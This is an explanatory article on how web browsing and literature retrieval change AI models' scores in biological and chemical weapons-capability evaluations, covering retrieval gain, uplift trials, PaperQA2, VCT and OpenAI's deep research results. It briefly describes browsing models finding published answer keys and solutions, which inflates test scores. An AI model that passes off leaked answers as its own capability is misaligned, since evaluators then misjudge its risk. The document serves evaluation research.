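# Web browsing and document retrieval in biological and chemical capability assessments of AI models

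## What these assessments measure and where web access enters

Biological and chemical capability assessments test whether an AI model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. AI companies run them before releasing a model, and outside evaluators, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, run their own. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and many can search the web while they work. This complicates the tests, because a model that looks things up may score higher on dangerous knowledge even when anyone with a search engine could have found the same page. Researchers therefore measure how a model's scores change when it can search. In separate studies, they compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

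The concern is that a model could enable more people to do such work. In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its next models could help even people with no scientific background create dangerous agents (Fortune, 2025). Much of the relevant knowledge is also used in medicine and ordinary microbiology, so a developer cannot remove it without making the model worse for legitimate researchers. Testing helps the developer decide how much protection a model needs before release. Legal duties now affect this work too. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its safety practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

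### What a capability threshold does

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer defines in advance, together with the precautions it will take when a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model counts as High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It counts as Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a Critical model, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the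 recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

A model rated High can therefore still be released, but on different terms. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biological research, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and rated it High but below Critical. OpenAI then limited access to organisations that can show a legitimate scientific purpose and adequate security, according to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. For its general-purpose models, which anyone may use, OpenAI relies on training the model to refuse harmful requests, on automated monitors and on enforcement against accounts.

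The definition of High does not quantify "meaningfully", and OpenAI has applied the label before it was sure that a model met the definition. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser, as High without definitive evidence that the product would help a novice. OpenAI took the same position three weeks later in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again describes the rating as precautionary, and adds that laboratory studies with human participants "may ultimately change this conclusion".

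OpenAI released its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, 2026, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates both High in biology and chemistry. Neither seems to be a large advance in this area. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) noted that results on the High-level biology tests had fallen slightly, and SecureBio found both small gains and small losses. The definitions may soon change, since OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

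### Models answering questions alone

Most of the evidence behind these ratings comes from question sets. The evaluator grades the model's answers and compares its score with that of human experts. OpenAI's working hypothesis is that a novice's main obstacle is learning to do laboratory work, especially acquiring tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down and usually learn by doing or watching. Its four tests for the High level therefore focus on experiments that have gone wrong. The table gives OpenAI's reported results for GPT-6 Astra.

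| Test | Material | Expert marker | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions from SecureBio, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 questions on errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
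| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions on procedures not available online | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The marker for the tacit knowledge test is the score obtained by giving the experts' most common answer to each question. For the other three tests, it is roughly the 80th percentile of individual experts' scores. The expert panels are small. Only 12 people set the marker for TroubleshootingBench, so it depends on how two or three of them performed. OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra as above the marker on three of the four tests. The company is considering retiring two of those three because models may now score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

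The last column matters because GPT-6 Astra declined to answer many of the tacit knowledge questions, and it passes the marker on that test only if most of those refusals count as right answers. OpenAI presents the adjusted figure of 90% as a conservative upper bound, which is reasonable for a safety decision, but it does not measure what the model knows. SecureBio instead excludes refused questions. On that basis, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score of about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio cautions that such figures do not describe the help a member of the public would get with the safeguards switched on.

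A more direct remedy is to test a helpful-only model, a version made for testing that does not refuse harmful requests. Even then, the score may not be an upper bound on the model's capability. OpenAI reported that when SecureBio tested GPT-5 in 2025, the helpful-only version scored 37.7% on the virology test and the ordinary version scored 41.4%. Refusals were rare on those questions, so removing them could not raise the score much, and the two versions may have differed in other ways.

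In tests like these, web access is a tool that the evaluator can hand to the model or withhold. Closed-book testing withholds it: the model has no web search, documents or other outside sources, and answers from what it learned in training. With browsing, the model searches and reads the live web while it works on the task. Document retrieval is more confined. Software finds relevant passages in a fixed collection, such as a set of scientific papers, and puts them in front of the model before it answers. The effect of either kind of access is the retrieval gain:

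**retrieval gain = score with browsing or document retrieval − score closed-book**

Subtracting the score without search from the score with search measures the gain from search only if the model, questions and grading are the same in both runs, and the model did not find the test's answers online, a form of contamination. A single run with search switched on cannot show the gain. For a protein-prediction test at the Critical level, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra web search, data and a programming environment. The model scored 0.528, below the marker of 0.600. That score combines what the model had learned, the analysis it programmed and whatever its searches returned. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a similar setup for a different protein test, in which the model had a computer and a browser.

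How much browsing should help depends heavily on whether the answers are online. ProtocolQA draws on common published procedures, so a search could plausibly find the correct version. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists to write down procedures they had used, and to alter several steps of any that came from a publication. Some of the tacit knowledge questions are meant to be answerable only by people who have tried the procedure or who know the researchers involved. Browsing should add little on such material unless the model can work out the answer from related pages.

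### People attempting a task

A high score shows that a model can answer well-posed questions correctly. A novice may not know what to ask, may misread the answer, or may not notice that it is wrong, and must still carry out the work by hand. Researchers test whether a model helps with all of this by running trials with human participants. They randomly assign people to groups and give everyone the same task, such as a written exercise or a harmless laboratory procedure. The AI group can use one or more models, usually in addition to the web, while the internet-only group can use the web but no AI model.

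Uplift trials measure how much better people do with a model than with the resources they would have had anyway. Those resources include the web, so the comparison group has access to it. Otherwise, the model would get credit for every fact that a participant could have found in a few minutes with a search engine. The AI group normally has the web too, so trials of models that cannot browse seldom test work done without web sources, because participants can still search by hand and paste what they find into the conversation.

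### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Let *p*(AI) be the share of the AI group that completes the task, and *p*(net) the share of the internet-only group. The simplest measure of uplift is the difference between them:

**uplift = *p*(AI) − *p*(net)**

The risk ratio divides one share by the other. ("Risk" is a term from medical statistics and here means only the probability of success.)

**risk ratio = *p*(AI) ÷ *p*(net)**

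The odds ratio compares odds, which are successes divided by failures:

**odds ratio = [*p*(AI) ÷ (1 − *p*(AI))] ÷ [*p*(net) ÷ (1 − *p*(net))]**

In a hypothetical study, 100 novices attempt a task, 50 in an internet-only group and 50 in an AI group. Ten succeed in the internet-only group and 20 in the AI group.

| Measure (invented numbers) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 40% − 20% | 20 percentage points |
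| Risk ratio | 40% ÷ 20% | 2.0 |
| Odds ratio | (20 ÷ 30) ÷ (10 ÷ 40) | 2.67 |

All three describe the same trial. If the model made no difference, the difference would be 0 and the ratios would be 1. The odds ratio is the easiest to misread. People with the model were twice as likely to succeed, not 2.67 times as likely, even though the odds ratio is 2.67. Researchers still report it because it is what they get from logistic regression, a standard method that lets them adjust for factors such as participants' earlier training.

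When success is rare, a large ratio can correspond to a small difference. If 1% of the internet-only group and 2% of the AI group succeeded, the risk ratio would still be 2.0 and the odds ratio about 2.02, but the difference would be one percentage point. It would be accurate to say either that AI doubled the chance of success or that it added one success per hundred attempts, but the two descriptions would leave very different impressions. If nobody in the internet-only group succeeded, which can easily happen with a hard task, only the difference could be calculated, because both ratios would require dividing by zero.

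Small groups also make the estimate imprecise. In the hypothetical trial of 100 people, the usual 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.5 to 37.5 percentage points, so the result would be compatible with the model having helped very little or a great deal.

### Why retrieval gain and uplift can diverge

A retrieval gain, whether large or small, does not reliably show whether browsing makes a model dangerous. The next table, also invented, shows two models that take the same question test and that novices use for the same practical task.

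| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score closed-book | 30% | 70% |
| Score with browsing | 70% | 73% |
| **Retrieval gain** | **40 points** | **3 points** |
| Internet-only group: share succeeding | 40% | 40% |
| AI group: share succeeding | 43% | 70% |
| **Uplift (difference)** | **3 points** | **30 points** |

Model A has little relevant knowledge but searches well. Browsing raises its score a lot, but participants find the same pages themselves, so having the model hardly helps them. Model B absorbed most of the literature in training, so searching rarely adds anything new. It gives novices help that a search engine does not, such as working out from a clumsy description why an attempt failed. With browsing, the two models score nearly the same on the questions, so that score does not show which one helps novices more either.

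The two quantities diverge because they compare different things. Retrieval gain sets a model against itself without the web, and uplift sets people with a model against people without one. To learn what browsing contributes to uplift, a researcher would need two AI groups, one with a browsing model and one with the same model closed-book. Subtracting one group's uplift from the other's makes the internet-only rate cancel out:

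**[*p*(browsing) − *p*(net)] − [*p*(closed-book) − *p*(net)] = *p*(browsing) − *p*(closed-book)**

Browsing could add almost nothing if participants with the closed-book model searched well enough themselves. It could also add a lot if the model picked out the one relevant paper among hundreds, or fitted a published remedy to a particular person's failed experiment. In both cases, every page the model read might be public. It remains unclear whether browsing mainly returns what a person could find anyway or makes the model more useful to someone who means to misuse it.

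## Published biology and chemistry tests: what searching the literature adds

Several published tests of ordinary biology and chemistry show that how much a model gains from searching scientific papers depends heavily on the question. Retrieval can raise a score by tens of percentage points when the answer is in one particular document, but it can lower the score when the task is a calculation or when the model could already answer correctly without it.

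### How document retrieval works

A model can read only so much text at once, and irrelevant text can mislead it, so retrieval software has to pick a few passages from what may be millions. PaperQA2, built by the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, is a well-documented example. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes its steps.

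A language model turns the question into keywords and sends them to an academic search service, which returns about a dozen papers. The software converts each paper into plain text and cuts it into passages of somewhat under 2,000 words. Neighbouring passages overlap a little so a sentence at the boundary keeps its context.

Next, the software has to rank the passages against the question. A second model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar vectors. It does the same with the question. The software then calculates how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

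**similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)**

Here *q* is the question's vector and *p* is the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. A value near 1 means the passage and the question are probably about the same subject. PaperQA2 keeps the 30 passages with the highest values.

A passage can be about the right subject without containing the answer, so PaperQA2 adds a slower check. A language model reads each of the 30 passages alongside the question, summarises whatever is relevant, and rates the passage's relevance out of 10. The software gives the 5 to 15 highest-rated summaries to the model that writes the answer. That model must cite the summaries it uses or reply that it cannot answer.

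Simple retrieval systems go through such a sequence once. In an agent, a language model processes the search results and decides what to do next, such as trying different keywords or following the citations to and from a promising paper. PaperQA2's most accurate runs averaged 1.26 keyword searches per question, so most questions needed only one. Even so, accuracy fell significantly when Skarlinski and colleagues forced the software through a fixed sequence, because it found the right paper less often. Accuracy also fell when they removed the relevance check, but two of the weaker models they tried judged relevance so poorly that the system did better without it.

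### Finding one fact in one paper

FutureHouse tested PaperQA2 on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions. LitQA2 is part of LAB-Bench, a larger collection of biology research tasks that also includes ProtocolQA, which OpenAI adapted for its own assessments. Each LitQA2 answer appears in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. The question writers tested drafts with ChatGPT and Google Scholar and reworked those that proved too easy. LitQA2 is close to a best case for retrieval because its questions concern obscure intermediate findings, which a model is unlikely to have memorised and can seldom work out from general knowledge.

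Nine people who held or were studying for a doctorate in biology or a related science also answered LitQA2 questions. They had about a week, could use any online tool and their institutions' journal subscriptions, and earned more for correct answers. Skarlinski and colleagues asked them not to use AI but could not enforce this. In the table, accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision is the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

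| LitQA2 | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PaperQA (earlier version) | 36.7% | 76.5% |
| PaperQA2 | 66.0% | 85.2% |
| Nine biologists with the web | 67.7% | 73.8% |

PaperQA2 matched the biologists on accuracy and beat them on precision. Its precision was higher partly because it skipped more questions. It replied that it had insufficient information for about 22% of the questions, while the biologists' figures imply that they skipped about 8%.

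Models answering closed-book did worse on both measures than every retrieval system in the comparison except the commercial tool Elicit. The retrieval systems also differed greatly, with almost 30 points of accuracy between the two versions of PaperQA. A retrieval gain measured on LitQA2 therefore depends as much on the retrieval software as on the model, and a low gain may only mean that the evaluator used a poor search tool.

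Meta came closer to isolating the gain in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). It ran four open-weight models, which anyone can download, on LitQA2 both closed-book and with PaperQA2. Access to the tool "dramatically" raised the scores. LitQA2 was the only LAB-Bench task in the assessment on which at least one model matched or beat human experts. However, Meta had filled PaperQA2's collection with the papers that the question writers had used, so the right paper was always there to find. This is much easier than searching the whole literature.

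Meta also warns that a good tool can hide differences between models. With PaperQA2, its Code World Model scored about as well as Qwen3-Coder, which has 15 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In a safety assessment, a small model's closed-book score may therefore understate what it can do with a search tool. But the score with the tool is weak evidence of which model would be more useful on a problem that no paper answers.

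LitQA2 also shows how easily a test can be contaminated once a search reaches the open web. FutureHouse had published 147 of the questions on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. In a later round of human testing, several people scored above 90% on question sets where earlier participants had averaged 66%. Skarlinski and colleagues found that other websites had copied some of the questions and that an ordinary Google search now returned them, so they discarded the affected answers. PaperQA2 was unaffected only because it searched academic papers and not Google. A browsing model could have found the copied questions as the participants did.

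One defence against leaked answers is to keep some questions private. *Aviary* (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of LitQA2 with 199 public questions and 49 held back for testing. The researchers also replaced live searching with a fixed local collection containing more than 100 times as many papers as there are questions. The software still has many papers to search, and answers cannot leak into the collection after it is assembled.

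### When finding the paper is not enough

The newest version of these tests separates finding a document from using it. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, contains more than 1,900 tasks, including 168 literature questions called LitQA3. These questions have no answer options, so a model cannot score by elimination or a lucky guess. The tested models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did substantially better with tools on LitQA3 and on questions about patents and clinical trials.

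The gains were less useful for questions about supplementary files and specialised databases. Important details are often in a paper's supplementary files, but models with tools still answered questions about those files much less accurately than questions about the main text. Laurent and colleagues suspect this is because supplements come in a mixture of file types, such as PDFs, spreadsheets and images. Database questions remained among the hardest in the set. A model had to find the correct record among several with similar names, and then read the correct field.

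Laurent and colleagues prepared three versions of each question about figures and tables. The model received the image itself in the first version, the whole paper in the second, and neither in the third, so it had to find the paper first. Models read the image well when they received it directly, scored lower when they had to locate it within the paper, and scored lowest when they also had to find the paper.

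LABBench2 gave models both web search and the ability to run code, so its results don't isolate the gain from retrieval. The gains on DNA-sequence tasks probably came from running code. Search probably accounts for most of the gain on literature questions, which require little computation. Stronger models released since these tests may navigate databases better.

### Mixed results in chemistry

Retrieval helped with some chemistry tasks and had no effect on others. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on ChemRAG-Bench, a set of 1,932 questions they assembled. For each question, the software searched six collections: the chemical database PubChem, abstracts from the medical index PubMed, US patents, papers from Semantic Scholar, open textbooks and Wikipedia. It ranked passages by several methods, combined the rankings,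 and placed the top five documents before the question.

Retrieval raised the eight models' average score from about 30% closed-book to about 35%, a retrieval gain of about five percentage points, or 17.4% in relative terms. The gain varied widely between models. The next table gives it in percentage points for four of them.

| Task set | Llama 3.1 8B | ChemLLM | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
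| College chemistry, multiple choice | +9.3 | +5.6 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Textbook calculations | +0.3 | −6.7 | +3.6 | +2.8 |
| Molecules and reactions, multiple choice | −1.4 | −6.8 | +7.8 | +16.8 |
| Molecules and reactions, open-ended | +17.1 | −3.2 | +24.4 | +13.5 |
| **Average of the four** | **+6.3** | **−2.8** | **+8.8** | **+8.2** |

On college chemistry, retrieval raised the small Llama model's score by nine points and did nothing for the two stronger models. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the larger models had already learned this material in training. On calculation questions, using a stronger model helped far more than adding retrieval. OpenAI's early reasoning model, o1, scored 36 points higher than GPT-4o when neither used retrieval, and retrieval added about three points to o1's score. Some of the weaker models did worse on calculations with retrieval, perhaps because they could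 not tell which parts of the passages mattered.

A little algebra shows why a gain can be negative. Let *c* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly closed-book. Suppose that retrieval corrects a share *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones. Then:

**retrieval gain = (1 − *c*) × *f* − *c* × *s***

On college chemistry, o1 scored 85.8% closed-book. If the retrieved passages made 3% of its right answers wrong, they would have to correct 18% of its wrong answers to keep its score from falling. For a model starting from 30%, they would need to correct only about 1%. The gain from retrieval therefore tends to shrink as closed-book scores rise, even if the retrieval software is as good as before.

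The largest gains came on the open-ended tasks, such as predicting the product of a reaction or designing a molecule to fit a description, and depended on what was in the collection. GPT-3.5 scored 29.0% closed-book on these tasks, 56.7% with only the patents, which were among the smallest collections, and 27.7% with only Wikipedia. With everything combined it scored 45.8%, so the extra material pushed out some of the useful passages. Such a large gain from one small collection could also reflect contamination. If the patents contain some of the tested reactions, the model may have copied the outcomes instead of predicting them. Evaluators should check a collection for the test's own answers before interpreting the gain as a capability.

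Mirza and colleagues (2024), in *Are large language models superhuman chemists?*, compared models with chemists on ChemBench, a test separate from the similarly named question set in ChemRAG-Bench. The chemists could search the web for some of the questions, but the best models still outscored the best chemists on average. When the researchers gave a model PaperQA2's literature search, it still struggled with questions that depended on specific facts about chemicals. Those facts were mostly in specialised databases, which the chemists knew to consult, rather than in papers. Models also did poorly at predicting how many signals a molecule would produce in an NMR spectrum, a standard laboratory measurement. This requires working out the molecule's symmetry from its structure, so a literature search helps little unless someone has already published the answer.

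### Questions written to resist search

Some test writers try to make searching useless. The best-known example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, described in its subtitle as "Google-proof". Specialists in the relevant field scored 65% (Rein et al., 2023). Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. The web contains most of the underlying science, but these people did not know enough to recognise which parts applied, so their access to it did not show that they could use it.

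Even specialists with web access do badly on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a virology troubleshooting test that OpenAI and SecureBio use on new models. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed its 322 questions with 57 virologists, many of whom drew on niche problems from their own experiments, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the developers wanted to test tacit knowledge as well as recall. The writers therefore aimed for questions that a search engine could not answer, but they may not have fully succeeded, since Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says only that the questions are "meant" to achieve this.

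To set the baseline, the test's developers gave each expert questions from their own specialism, excluding any they had written or reviewed. The experts could use the internet and averaged 22.1%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary of the results.

The virologists' 22% on VCT sounds worse than it is because of the grading. Each question presents a list of statements, and a respondent scores only by selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. An expert who judged each of five statements correctly 75% of the time would get the whole question right only 24% of the time (0.75⁵), if the judgements were independent. Comparing the virologists' score with the biologists' 68% on LitQA2 therefore doesn't show how much more useful the web was for one test than for the other. But both groups could search, and the virologists still misjudged at least one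 statement on most questions in their own field.

Models had passed the expert average by spring 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts on questions matched to their specialisms. A year later, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had outscored all of them. GPT-5.5 refused none of the questions.

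SecureBio's account of that run mentions no search tool for VCT and lists web search only for a separate set of protein-design tasks, which the model carried out as an agent. The 52% therefore seems to be a closed-book score. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer comparison of 13 open-weight models on a revised, text-only version of VCT, and specifies that the models had no tools and one turn per question. The next table compares some of these results with the experts' averages.

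| Model | Version of VCT | Model | Experts with the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Original | 43.8% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | Original, 322 questions | 52.0% | 22.1% |
| Code World Model | Text only, 101 questions | 23.8% | 22.0% |
| Beam | Revised, text only, 107 questions | 52.0% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Revised, text only, 107 questions | 56.4% | 21.1% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the questions differ, but the gap between Reflection AI's closed-book results and the experts' scores is too wide for the choice of questions to explain. Several models without web access now do much better at troubleshooting than specialists with it, and anyone can download two of these models. Code World Model, which Meta built for programming, scored only about as well as the experts, so being recent is not enough for a model to reach 50%.

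Browsing can raise a model's score by at most the share of questions it misses closed-book. On VCT, that is 48 points for GPT-5.5 and about 39 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores about 61%. The real gain is probably far smaller, because some of the missed questions require interpreting a photograph or judging which of several plausible faults is to blame, and the experts' results suggest that searching seldom answers such questions. A model might gain more from searching than the experts did, since it can read dozens of papers in the time a virologist takes to read one.

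## OpenAI's deep research and ChatGPT agent: the same tests with and without browsing

Deep research, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and writes a report with citations. At launch, OpenAI directly measured how much browsing raised scores on biological threat tests. The gain was one to four percentage points on the four tests for which OpenAI stated it. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released five months later, also browses, and it scored about as well as o3 on most of the same tests. But outside testers found that it did better on questions answered in a few particular papers, and OpenAI treated it as High capability.

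### Deep research's scores

Deep research runs on an early version of o3 that OpenAI optimised for browsing. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports results for the launched version, which had full safety training, and for an unreleased research version, which lacked the launched version's additional safety training and refused less often. OpenAI tested deep research with and without browsing. The model could also write and run Python code, but only on a system without internet access.

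One of the tests, BioLP-Bench, contains 800 questions about correcting faults in 11 laboratory procedures. Another, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and OpenAI used its 1,520 biology questions. Both tests are public, and so is the question set that OpenAI adapted to make ProtocolQA Open-Ended.

| Test | Questions | Questions public? | Closed-book | With browsing | Retrieval gain |
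|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | Yes, in an earlier form | 27% | 28% | +1 point |
| BioLP-Bench | 800 | Yes | Above 38.4% | Above 38.4% | +2 points |
| WMDP biology | 1,520 | Yes | 87% | 90% | +3 points |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | No | 68% | 72% | +4 points |

The 38.4% in the BioLP-Bench row is the experts' score, which deep research beat both with and without browsing. The WMDP score without browsing comes from subtracting OpenAI's stated gain from the score with browsing.

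OpenAI gave deep research's scores on the tacit knowledge test "with and without browsing" as 68% and 72%, which would mean that browsing lowered the score. But it also reported a 4% gain from browsing on the same test. The table therefore assumes that OpenAI printed the two scores in the wrong order, and lists 72% with browsing and 68% without. OpenAI again reported "some uplift from browsing" on this test in July, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it.

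Most of these gains are hard to distinguish from chance. On ProtocolQA, one percentage point is about one question. On the tacit knowledge test, four points is two or three questions. If a model whose true score was 70% took two different 60-question tests of equal difficulty, its scores would differ by more than four points about 60% of the time. WMDP is much longer, so a gap of three points or more would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. These calculations overstate the noise, since deep research answered the same questions in both conditions, but the WMDP gain still deserves the most confidence of the four.

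Browsing could have added at most 13 points on WMDP and 73 on ProtocolQA, where it added one. The small gain on ProtocolQA is surprising because the correct versions of the procedures are probably online. OpenAI did not explain the result. The model may have found the right procedure but been unable to tell which difference had caused the failure, or it may have seldom searched for it. A poor search tool is a less likely explanation, because deep research scored 86% on PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people, while OpenAI's older model o1 scored 55%. They are different models, so the 31-point gap does not measure the gain from retrieval, but deep research could clearly look up facts.

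The card has no comparable result for chemistry. OpenAI ran the chemistry part of WMDP but left out the scores, and it prioritizes biology because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. The biological and chemical rating therefore depended mostly on biology.

Refusals made another test useless for measuring the effect of browsing. OpenAI and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific had written long-form questions about creating biological threats. The launched version reliably refused to answer them and scored 0% on the parts concerning physical work, while the research version scored above 20% in every category without browsing. Comparing only the launched version's scores would have shown no gain from browsing, regardless of the model's abilities.

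### Why OpenAI credits browsing on the virology questions

OpenAI also gave deep research 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, using an earlier format in which the model chose a single answer to each question. People averaged about 40% in this format and 22% in the harder one that SecureBio later recommended. With browsing, the launched version of deep research scored 55% and the research version scored 62%.

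OpenAI says browsing improved performance here because the model found useful information online. It argues that SecureBio had kept the questions private, so the model could not have looked up their solutions and any improvement must have come from material about the underlying virology. The questions' privacy is a good reason to rule out copied answers, but it does not show how much browsing helped. OpenAI's discussion of the test includes no closed-book score. The research version did beat GPT-4o by 21 points, according to OpenAI, but GPT-4o was an older and generally weaker model, so much of that lead probably had nothing to do with the web.

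Biosecurity experts from Signature Science, a company that works on national security in the life sciences, tried to use the research version of deep research to come up with new biological threats. They thought o1 had been good at gathering relevant knowledge, and that deep research went further by connecting ideas from separate sources. None of the 31 scenarios they analysed reached the High level, and the model never produced an idea that was both new and technically feasible. Another group of experts judged that deep research would not fully enable an average novice.

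OpenAI rated deep research Medium, which was below High in its framework at the time. It judged that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It also said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices and that it expected them to do so soon.

### How browsing contaminates a test

Contamination used to be mainly a problem with training data. A model that had seen a test's answers during training could recall them instead of solving the problems. Developers dealt with this by removing test questions from the training data, but a model that can browse may still find the answers online.

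Suppose a research group publishes 100 troubleshooting questions with an answer key. Other websites copy the file, and people discuss the harder questions on a forum. A developer keeps all of this out of its training data, then runs the test with browsing enabled. The model cannot work out question 12, so it searches for part of the wording, finds the forum discussion, and rewrites the solution in its own words. A grader who sees only the final answer gives it full marks for a correct diagnosis.

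The score then overstates how well the model would do on a new problem. This matters for a safety assessment because someone troubleshooting a failed experiment will not find an answer key for it online.

Many leaks are less obvious. OpenAI found that a model could come across part of a solution without looking for one. A model could also search for a solution and find only an account of a different problem, but OpenAI does not count this as contamination. Relevant pages that were not written about the test are the hardest for an evaluator to judge. If a model reads a paper explaining why a technique fails and applies the explanation to the question, it has done what a good researcher would do, so the evaluator wants the score to include that kind of help but exclude leaked answers.

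A measured retrieval gain mixes several effects:

**measured gain = questions solved with useful information + questions solved with leaked answers − questions spoiled by misleading pages**

OpenAI treated the small differences on ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench as evidence that leaked answers had little influence. This is reasonable, because a model that had found the answer key would have gained far more than one or two points. However, a few leaked answers could still have helped if misleading pages led the model to get a similar number of other questions wrong. The largest of the four gains was on the tacit knowledge test, whose questions OpenAI had never published, whereas leaks should have raised scores most on the public tests. With differences this small, though, the order could easily be chance.

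### A worked example from hacking contests

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of deep research are an example of serious contamination. OpenAI gave deep research more than 100 public challenges from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Contestants often publish their solutions, some of which include the flag.

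Browsing seemed to help a great deal. Given 12 attempts at each professional-level challenge, the model solved 47% closed-book and 70% with browsing. A challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so the model needed to find a published solution only once.

OpenAI then removed attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online. It also switched to the single-attempt success rate because some challenges no longer had 12 valid attempts. The first two columns of figures in the table are OpenAI's.

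| Level of challenge | Success with browsing, all attempts | After removing tainted attempts | Smallest share of attempts that were tainted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% | 9% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39.0% | 29% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% | 14% |

The last column is an estimate. Let *a* be the success rate over all attempts, *c* the rate over the clean ones, and *t* the share of attempts that were tainted. If every tainted attempt succeeded, and each rate simply pools all the attempts, then:

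**a = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *c*, so *t* = (*a* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)**

For the professional challenges, this gives (0.296 − 0.177) ÷ (1 − 0.177), or about 14%. If some tainted attempts failed, the share must have been higher. Even at this minimum, about half of the model's professional-level successes involved a hint or solution from the web.

After OpenAI removed these attempts, the model's success rates with and without browsing were within the margin of error of each other. OpenAI concluded that browsing might not meaningfully improve the model's hacking ability, and that most of the apparent gain came from contamination.

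The correction is imperfect because it also changes which challenges are compared. Attempts at well-known challenges are more likely to turn up a published solution, so OpenAI removed more of them. If well-known challenges are also easier, those left in the browsing results are harder on average than those in the closed-book results, which makes browsing look less useful than it is. Some of the removed attempts might also have succeeded without the published solution. The analysis therefore shows that the original gain was badly inflated, but the real gain may still have been above zero.

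### Keeping the answers away from the model

The safest remedy is to write questions that have never been online, as OpenAI did for the tacit knowledge test and SecureBio did for its virology questions. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, goes further by using laboratory procedures that are also unavailable online. Writing new questions costs more than reusing a public test because the evaluator has to pay specialists to write and check everything. Keeping the questions private also makes the results harder for outsiders to examine, and a single careless upload can make the questions public.

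When a test is already public, the evaluator can restrict what the model reads. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI ran ProtocolQA with browsing but removed search results from a list of blocked websites. It then used an automated classifier to check the record of each attempt for apparent cheating, and staff reviewed every flagged attempt by hand.

These methods can miss leaks. A blocklist covers only sites that someone has already found, so it may not include a recent forum discussion. Staff review only the attempts that the classifier flags, so any it misses stay in the score. The evaluator can also be too strict. Blocking every site that mentions a laboratory procedure would remove the leaks, but also ordinary scientific information that a real user could find.

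A more careful search for leaked answers changed how o3 compared with human experts on ProtocolQA. In spring 2025, OpenAI reported that a helpful-only version of o3 scored 43% with browsing, just above the median expert's 42%. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gave the same model a lower score, which OpenAI attributed to "further decontamination efforts". Every model in the new comparison, including o3, scored below the median expert.

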